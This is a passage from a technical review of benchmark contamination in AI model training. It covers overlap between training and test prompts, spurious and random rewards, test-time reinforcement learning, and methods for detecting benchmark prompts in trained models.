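The clearest case of template overlap is BLIP3o-60k, whose images came from GPT-4o's image generator. As described earlier, removing its roughly 7,000 templated pairs lowered a fine-tuned model's GenEval score by four points. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* also reports that the model scored 72.9 before fine-tuning, so the templated pairs account for about a third of the 12-point gain from fine-tuning on the full dataset. Fine-tuning the same model on a set of Midjourney images raised its score only to 74.76.

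In a second training method, the model learns to reconstruct the pictures and never sees their captions. With this method, removing the 7,000 pairs lowered the score by less than half a point, which suggests that the benefit came from seeing templated text together with a suitable picture. The evidence is limited to one result per condition. The deleted pairs may also have taught general skills with short prompts, such as giving each object its own colour, and DPG-Bench's long descriptions would be a poor test of those skills. The paper's headline GenEval score of 0.90 comes from a model first fine-tuned on BLIP3o-60k. The paper's best score without that kind of data is 0.86.

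The best-documented overlap between preference data and a benchmark involves RewardBench, which tests reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained reward models on Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a collection of about 82,000 answer pairs. RewardBench's maintainers warned them of an overlap and supplied a script that searches for shared runs of 7 to 13 words. The team ran it on their own data and on two other popular sets.

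| Training set | Training prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.2 (cleaned) | 445 | 460 |

Cleaning removed 92% of the training prompts that matched RewardBench prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. The team had deleted matches from just one source, Magpie Ultra, which contained many near-copies of the same RewardBench prompts. The first version of the training data had about eight matching prompts for every RewardBench prompt with a match.

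Those prompts may have entered the dataset without anyone copying them deliberately. Magpie Ultra's creators gave Llama 3.1 405B only the opening of a conversation and let it write the user's question. RewardBench's maintainers suspect that the model was trained on the test prompts and reproduced them. Prompts also move from training sets into benchmarks. RewardBench, for example, includes some prompts from Alpaca, a common training set, because it draws on sources that reuse them.

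*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used preference dataset of about 64,000 prompts, 811 of which were deliberately taken from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Preference 700K lists UltraFeedback among its sources, and such combined datasets can inherit an overlap even if their builders never use the benchmark directly.

### When cleaning the data raises the score

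When Liu, Zeng and colleagues retrained both of their reward models on the cleaned data, the 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 93.8 to 94.3. If overlap inflates scores, removing it should have lowered them. Deleting the remaining matches as well made almost no difference.

These gains are small, and the comparison is imperfect because the team used a validation set to decide when to stop the retraining but does not describe doing so for the original run. Category scores also moved in different directions. On the difficult chat comparisons, the smaller model gained 1.1 points and the larger one lost 1.5.

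Still, the result gives no sign of inflation, plausibly because a matching prompt puts only the question into the training data, not the benchmark's two answers or the label for which is better. In Magpie Ultra, Llama wrote the answers and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose between them. If ArmoRM's choices conflict with RewardBench's labels, training on those pairs lowers the benchmark score, and deleting them raises it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest something close to this but left a closer examination of the deleted pairs to later work.

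BLIP3o-60k paired each templated prompt with an image from a strong generator, which is about as close to a correct answer as image generation offers, and the overlap with the benchmark raised the score. In reinforcement learning, a training prompt comes with a reward instead of an answer, so the effect of training on a test prompt should depend on how well the reward agrees with the benchmark's scorer. A count of matching prompts does not measure that agreement.

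Ranking training sets by their overlap would be misleading too. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.9 on RewardBench after training on Preference 700K and 92.5 after training on Skywork's first version, even though Preference 700K has nearly three times as many matches. The two sets differ in many other ways, including how carefully their builders selected the pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later used several language models to filter and extend their own data, and reached 96.8 with the larger model. They could not tell whether this score reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

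### Prompts from a live evaluation platform

Some benchmarks, such as Chatbot Arena, have no fixed list of prompts to search for. Chatbot Arena's users submit their own prompts and vote between two anonymous answers. The companies whose models write the answers receive those prompts and can train on them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the platform's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. They also fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture.

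The platform's operators replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment did not measure human votes on the live site. They are correct, so the doubled win rate is only limited evidence about the leaderboard. Still, the experiment suggests that training on a platform's prompts improves results on tests from the same source.

Training on Arena prompts is less clearly a fault than training on GenEval's templates. Arena prompts are real requests, and a model that has learned to handle them may better serve the people who send them. However, its score is then a weaker guide to how well it serves everyone else.

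### A 2026 protocol and what it can miss

Liu, Feng and colleagues trained an agent that steers an image generator through several attempts at a picture. They drew the training prompts from an internal pool of 923,274 and compared that pool with three benchmarks, including GenEval. They measured overlap by cosine similarity, the 5-gram Jaccard index, 5-gram and 8-gram containment, and shared runs of 13 words. No benchmark prompt crossed a threshold, and they concluded that contamination did not inflate their results.

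The longer n-grams were unlikely to find any overlap with GenEval because its prompts are short. The longest have twelve words, so a 13-word match is impossible. The 254 prompts for single objects, counting and colours have at most seven words, so they can't produce an 8-word match either. The 5-gram measures are better evidence. "A photo of a bench" has five words, so a pool full of GenEval-style prompts would have produced many matches, but Liu, Feng and colleagues report almost none.

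Liu, Feng and colleagues' audit is weaker for T2I-ReasonBench, which has separate categories for idioms, text in images, entities and scientific reasoning. The team had a language model write additional training prompts on idioms and science. For the science prompts, they instructed it to keep a motif that could become "a benchmark-like scientific prompt", but did not name a benchmark. Such prompts can resemble a type of test item without sharing its wording, so n-gram measures would miss them. T2I-ReasonBench had the highest cosine similarities of the three benchmarks, though still below 0.8. The team attributes this to generic descriptions of natural phenomena and may well be right, but the deliberately added science prompts are another possible cause.

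Training prompts for language models can resemble a benchmark's items in the same way. The training set in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* contains about 5,000 instruction-following prompts, 5,000 writing prompts and 3,000 synthetic requests for help with decisions. Where a prompt states a checkable constraint, the reward includes a small program that tests it. These programs check word counts, required keywords, fixed openings and endings, and punctuation. The IFEval benchmark tests the same kinds of constraint.

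Training a model on the kind of task that IFEval tests is a sensible way to teach it to follow instructions, and excluding every such prompt would leave little to train on. But the four models in the study were trained on this kind of task, which affects how to read their gains of 2 to 12 points on IFEval.

### Duplicates that share no wording

Developers of large language models mostly rely on string matching to find benchmark prompts in training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) surveys the methods disclosed for nine model releases. All the named methods compare strings, with n-gram lengths ranging from 10 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check, and it gives no details.

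To see what such methods miss, Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data behind Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They embedded all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each item in two programming benchmarks, they collected the closest training texts and used Gemini models to check whether any was a semantic duplicate, meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. This check found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and for 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of competition problems.

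They then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differ and only the algorithm is the same. For example, one MBPP item asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function that does this in another programming language. Any large collection of code will contain a match like this, and few people would call it a leak. The judge applied this definition conservatively. In a check on 190 hand-labelled items, it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other.

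In the same search, almost none of the closest candidate pairs with a cosine below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8. The share of duplicates rose most steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, so an auditor who set the threshold at 0.8 would have missed many of them. These figures come from one embedding model applied mostly to code and do not transfer directly to the smaller model that Liu, Feng and colleagues used on image prompts.

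Spiesberger and colleagues also measured whether semantic duplicates raise scores. They used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no duplicates in the data they had searched. They generated four new stories from the underlying logic of each mystery in one half of the set, and put these 500 stories into a training set of 10,000 examples. They estimated that an MBPP item naturally has four duplicates per 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the mysteries than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap was due to the clean model getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

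The most informative result is the gain on mysteries that had no duplicate in training. In a separate experiment that trained only on duplicates, Olmo 3's accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose equally on mysteries with and without a duplicate in training. Seeing a version of a particular mystery helped no more than practising on others of its kind, a pattern that template overlap would also produce.

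Spiesberger and colleagues argue that duplication itself matters, not just similarity of topic, because training on the nearest non-duplicates in the corpus hardly changed the score. But they found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in that corpus, so the nearest non-duplicates were not very similar to the test items. New mysteries of the same type, unrelated to any test item, would have made a better comparison.

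Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Training on duplicates of ZebraLogic's puzzles did not raise accuracy, and the most heavily altered duplicates lowered it by more than 8 points. Training on duplicates of MBPP tasks raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the duplicates improved general programming ability more than they taught the model a particular test.

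### Closed data and the size of the effect

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot run these audits on the most widely used models. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against holding the results against Olmo 3, since they could find its duplicates only because its developers are unusually open. Readers have to take more on trust when developers audit their own data. Nobody outside the team can repeat Liu, Feng and colleagues' check of their internal prompt pool, for example. Their audit also covers only the prompts they used to train the agent, which started from Qwen3-VL and sends its instructions to FLUX.2. Either of those models could already have been trained on GenEval's prompts.

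Even with complete access to the training data, counting copied benchmark prompts does not show how much they raised a model's score. In Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles, despite the developers' own filter. The developers have since corrected the error. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. However, the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies, and reinforcement learning on clean puzzles might also have added several points. Measuring the copies' effect would require a second training run, identical except for the copied puzzles.

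## Experiments that train on benchmark prompts

Interest in controlled training experiments grew in 2025, when a popular family of models improved on mathematics benchmarks after training that should have taught it nothing.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. They replaced it with progressively worse rewards and tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the model scored 49.4% before training.

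| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The commonest of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Other model families seldom responded this way. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly performed about the same or got worse under the random and wrong rewards.

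The gains also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the coin-flip reward raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, written after the cutoff of every model in the study, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year's benchmark has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and these changes may be negligible.

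### Unfinished questions and new arithmetic

A model that had already read the older problems would show this pattern. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by cutting each problem short and letting the models continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

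The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

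Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2% and 1%.

This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained the older problems, but it does not show that memory caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates problems Qwen could not have seen by stringing together 1 to 20 arithmetic operations on random integers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 problems of a given length and tested on 300 others.

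Exact answers often have many decimals, so a pass-or-fail reward would almost never have been positive. They used partial credit instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where a is the model's answer, b is the true one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 to a problem whose true answer is 100 earns about 0.75.

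With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 answers from the starting model. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought small gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main reason random rewards had worked on MATH-500.

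RandomCalculation is newer than MATH-500, but it also tests different skills, which weakens the comparison. Long decimal arithmetic requires accuracy at every step but little choice of method, so random rewards might fail on it even if they could help with unseen competition problems. AIME 2025 is more similar to MATH-500, and random rewards did little there either, but it has only 30 problems.

### Rival explanations

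A coin-flip reward carries no information about the answer, so the training algorithm must favour some outputs over others. The likely source of this bias is clipping, GRPO's limit on each update. Clipping typically keeps a token's probability within 20% of its old value by ignoring updates that would move it further in the same direction.

When rewards are random, clipping raises the probability of tokens that were already likely. For example, a token with a probability of 0.85 has clipping limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability cannot exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit, and clipping only blocks further decreases below 0.68. Random rewards push equally hard in both directions, so on balance the probability drifts upward. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and does not drift in this way.

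Both teams use this mechanism but disagree about what it strengthens in Qwen. Wu and colleagues think it strengthens memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis. Shao and colleagues make clipping their main explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper, and their example of what it strengthens is Qwen's habit of writing solutions as Python code.

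Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python, although the model could not run it. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 95%. Making the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

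The Python habit does not explain all of these gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the gain from rewarding the answer's format disappeared, but the MATH-500 gain from rewarding wrong answers did not. When they ran the random reward without clipping, it brought no reliable gain, though results varied widely between runs and some improved by luck.

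Memorised answers cannot explain everything either, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy on common benchmarks when the numbers in a problem change, which would make a stored answer wrong. Wu and colleagues reply that the wording of Qwen's solutions before and after random-reward training overlapped much more on MATH-500 (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on RandomCalculation (0.25). This is consistent with the model retrieving stored text, but a stable way of writing solutions to familiar kinds of problem would produce much the same result.

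Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, sharply lowers the base model's accuracy. They think much of the apparent improvement comes from the model adapting to the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note by Shao's team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4 points on MATH-500 without any training, which is close to the whole gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

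Another explanation is that strong models benefit from almost any reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites work in which clipping was too weak to provide a signal and models outside the Qwen family also gained. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that its training data does not overlap with Qwen's. This does not affect Wu and colleagues' main evidence, which concerns the test problems.

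*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against contamination as a complete explanation. The team tested saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out copied answers. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from just after the start of mid-training, a stage that adds curated and task-focused data. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later checkpoint had written the training answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

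The results varied widely between runs. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80%. A developer who tried 16 random seeds and published the best would have reported a gain of 66 points from a reward that contained no information.

Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score of another mid-training checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never passed 23%. Training without actual problems could therefore bring out an ability the model already had. The source of that ability is less clear. New test problems rule out copied answers, but the task-focused data in mid-training may have included problems built from the same templates.

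Qwen2.5 had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500, but how much of the gain came from this seems to be an open question, as *Checking the Checkers* says. On every account, though, the model did not learn the mathematics from the reward. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends a random-reward run as a control. With this control, about 8 of the 29 points gained by Qwen2.5-Math-7B are attributable to the information in the correct rewards.

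### Copies of MATH in pretraining

Qwen's developers have not published its training data, so outsiders don't know how many copies of MATH the data contained. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled the number of copies by pretraining models from scratch. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and their training data contained 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems with solutions.

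Scores stayed near those of the clean models with ten copies or fewer of the test set, then jumped at one hundred. One hundred copies is a large amount of contamination. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so the copies made up 2% of its data.

Even a single copy of the test in the training data lowered the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text of the solutions. With one copy, almost every model reached a lower loss than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate for a clean model with unlimited computing power. The comparison is shaky because the estimate extrapolates from very small models, but it illustrates that a model can predict a test's text much better without scoring any higher on the test.

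The gains came entirely from recitation, as even the most contaminated models scored close to zero when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. By contrast, the larger models that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on semantic duplicates also improved on test items without duplicates. Model size is a likely reason for the difference, because a model with 344 million parameters can barely do competition mathematics and so can learn little from a worked solution except its text.

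Reciting a long solution is fragile because one wrong token can derail it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the average loss on the t-th token of a solution roughly follows E + At^(−α). E is a level of uncertainty that never goes away, and α describes how quickly the model becomes surer as more of the solution is already written. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reciting a solution of T tokens without a slip:

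$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

If E is above zero, the chance shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero, the chance depends on α. With A = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the model reproduces 100 tokens of the solution 17% of the time and 400 tokens 2% of the time. With α = 1.5, the chance never falls below 82%, however long the solution is. Schaeffer and colleagues call this case lock-in, and it appears at high doses.

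The sampling temperature matters for the same reason. At temperature 0, the model always writes its most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Raising the temperature lowers the effective α, so the model may make errors at 1 in a solution that it recites perfectly at 0. Memorised solutions are therefore most likely to be reproduced when a benchmark is run at temperature 0. Going from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but divided those of heavily contaminated ones by up to 40. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

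### How later training hides or exposes contamination

Developers usually continue training a model long after it has processed a leaked test. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained on up to 16 times as much data while keeping the number of copies of the test fixed, the contaminated models' advantage shrank.

Fine-tuning the models on MATH's official training problems, which do not include the test problems, lowered the loss on the test set for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set and raised it for those trained on more. On problems with altered numbers, the same fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models were getting better at new problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised. A drop in benchmark performance after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the effect of contamination is fading, although a developer would normally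 read it as damage.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that fine-tuning can also bring back the effects of contamination. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each run, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of MBPP and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Scores jumped when the models trained on the copies, but the gap between the contaminated and clean versions had nearly closed by the end of the run.

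Both versions then went through the same post-training, which included no test items, and the gap reappeared. After GRPO or fine-tuning on example solutions, the contaminated version led by more than 2 points in all but one reported comparison, and by up to 4. An audit of the pretrained model would have missed most of this difference.

The two studies are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared two models after the same post-training. The fine-tuning that hurt performance also followed exposure to more than five copies of the benchmark. However, the gaps Kocyigit and Yildirim found are small, and their error bars do not include the variation between training runs.

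Kocyigit and Yildirim also checked whether the contaminated models' advantage carried over to other tests. It did not after fine-tuning on example solutions. After GRPO, the contaminated models also led on GSMPlus and HumanEval, though by a smaller margin, so Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into general skill. GSMPlus is weak evidence for this because its problems are edited versions of GSM8K's, and remembering the originals could help solve them. HumanEval is a better test because its problems are not derived from MBPP's.

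In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), fine-tuning on test items added 8.8 points on average across six benchmarks, and subsequent reinforcement learning with GRPO made the contamination harder to detect.

### Familiar kinds of instruction

Template overlap is easiest to study when a benchmark's templates form a short, known list. Each of IFEval's 541 prompts combines a task with one to three constraints from a list of 25 types, and a small program checks each constraint. Developers can generate unlimited training prompts from the same constraint types and use the same programs to compute the reward.

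Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a second benchmark, IFBench, to measure how well such training generalizes. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They also wrote 29 other types for training, called IFTrain, which appear in neither benchmark.

Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval and below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to IFEval. But they chose IFBench's constraints partly for their difficulty, so even a model that had never seen IFEval would probably score lower on IFBench.

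Their training experiments are more informative. They started from a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO on the constraint types from IFEval and IFTrain. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The gain was larger on IFBench, whose constraint types the model had not trained on, although IFBench left more room to improve.

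In other runs they kept all of IFTrain and varied how many of IFEval's constraint types they added. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but the number made little difference to IFBench scores, so training on the exact types helped mainly on the benchmark that used them. The numbers inside a constraint also mattered. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

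IFBench has new prompts and new types of constraint, but its programs, like IFEval's, check only whether the answer meets the constraint, not whether it does the task. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this omission by training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and testing it on five benchmarks. Three of these, including their own LIFT-Bench, also grade other aspects of the answer.

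| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | +5.2 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | +16.0 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | +2.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | −1.8 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | −0.8 |

Meanwhile, the median answer on separate validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. During training, some highly rewarded answers contained little more than the required words. The falls on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are small, but a model that had become 16 points better at following instructions should have scored higher on both. Pyatkin and colleagues had noticed a similar problem when their trained Tülu model fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality. They suggest adding a preference model to the reward.

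Training on Goldstein and colleagues' own dataset, where the model is also rewarded for producing the requested content, avoided the collapse in length. It raised the LIFT-Bench score by 39.9 points but the AdvancedIF and ComplexBench scores by less than one point each. LIFT-Bench's tasks come from the same generator as the training set, and its scoring function is also the training reward, so the 39.9-point gain has the same weakness as a gain on IFEval after training on IFEval's instruction types.

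### Training on the test questions openly

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the test questions. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the model answer each question 64 times and treat the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. They train the model on these rewards with GRPO, without giving it the true answers, and then test it on the same questions.

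| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

The method works even when the most common answer is wrong for most questions. On AIME 2024, the most common answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was initially right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the true answer is 7 and ten attempts give 12, 12, 12, 3, 5, 9, 20, 31, 44 and 7. The most common answer, 12, is wrong, but six of the ten rewards are still right because 3, 5, 9, 20, 31 and 44 are also wrong and get 0.

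Reward accuracy, however, can make the training signal look better than it is. In this example, training reinforces only the wrong answer, 12, and penalises the correct one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such failures on AMC, where repeatedly reinforcing wrong majority answers made performance on some problems worse than before. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness as confirmation bias.

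Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, as an upper limit, and training with majority voting scored almost as high. This suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit of training on a test without its answer key, so a promise not to have used the answers offers little protection against contamination. But the comparison uses the same model and benchmark on which rewards assigned by coin flip worked nearly as well as correct ones. When Shao and colleagues tried majority voting on other model families, it often brought no gain. Zuo and colleagues reported better results for Llama and Mistral, though the gains were mostly smaller than for Qwen.

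Some of the improvement is probably in the form of the answers. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% of those of medium difficulty, which is odd if the scores reflect mathematical ability. Training on the easiest problems raised its score on them to 71% and shortened its answers from 2,339 tokens to 624. Much of that gain may have come from learning to stop and state an answer.

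Test-time training is legitimate when the aim is to answer a particular batch of questions as well as possible. A company with 10,000 unlabelled documents to classify, for example, has no reason not to train its model on them. It is then fair to compare test-time training with other methods that have the same questions and a similar amount of computing, including a plain majority vote. Test-time training partly passes this comparison, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy after training was higher than the accuracy of the original model's majority vote over 64 attempts.

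The scores are not comparable with those of a model tested on questions that were not in its training data. The AIME 2024 result comes after 80 passes over the 30 questions, which is prompt contamination even though Zuo and colleagues disclose it. For Qwen, the vote may also have helped recover answers memorised in pretraining, since Wu and colleagues found traces of all three benchmarks in its pretraining.

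Scores on questions a model did not train on can show whether it improved generally or only on the benchmark used for training. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and found substantial gains on the others too. The same check would be more convincing on Llama or Mistral, with problems newer than the model, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B responds so readily to any reward.

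## Tests that look for benchmark prompts in a trained model

Outsiders usually have only the finished model, so they can't audit its training data or run controlled training experiments. They must judge from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular prompt, which researchers call membership inference. Wu and colleagues' test with truncated problems is a simple example. It works well for text that a model learned to predict in pretraining, but reinforcement learning leaves fainter traces of its prompts.

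### Why likelihood is a poor guide

Pretraining directly raises the probability of the training text, so detectors of pretraining data look for text that the model predicts unusually well. The most common measure is perplexity, which is low when the model gives each token a high probability. A variant called Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, on the assumption that memorised text contains few very unlikely ones.

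Reinforcement learning uses the prompt only as an input, and the answers it rewards differ from one step to the next. Training therefore does not necessarily make the prompt more likely, and a detector has no fixed answer to check. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, tested 13 variants of older detectors on four models. Given one prompt from the training set and one from outside it, the detectors identified the training prompt between 50% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

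The likelihood of training questions can still rise. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained from Qwen2.5 with PPO, a close relative of GRPO. Given only the standard text that precedes a user's question, the model wrote out some of its training questions word for word and then solved them. Many training questions had become more likely, some rising in probability from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The paper does not settle the cause, but one possibility is that models often restate the problem at the start of an answer, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the question's wording. The measurement covers only training questions, so similar questions outside the training set may have become more likely too.

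### Asking for a different answer

The loss of variety in a model's answers is a more promising trace. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning and counted the three-word pieces of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of the answers to a prompt. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training prompts and from 840 to 3,476 on other prompts. Because answers converged on both, detectors have to rely on the greater convergence on training prompts.

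*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this idea, called Self-Critique. The model first answers the question, always choosing its most probable next token. The tester then sends the question again with that answer attached and asks for a response that "follows a different reasoning path or provides an alternative solution". If training rewarded one way of reasoning about the question, the model should have trouble producing a different one.

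To compare the two answers, the tester records the entropy at each token:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.7 when two tokens are equally likely. Each answer thus gives a sequence of entropies, E₁ and E₂, and the score is

$$\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

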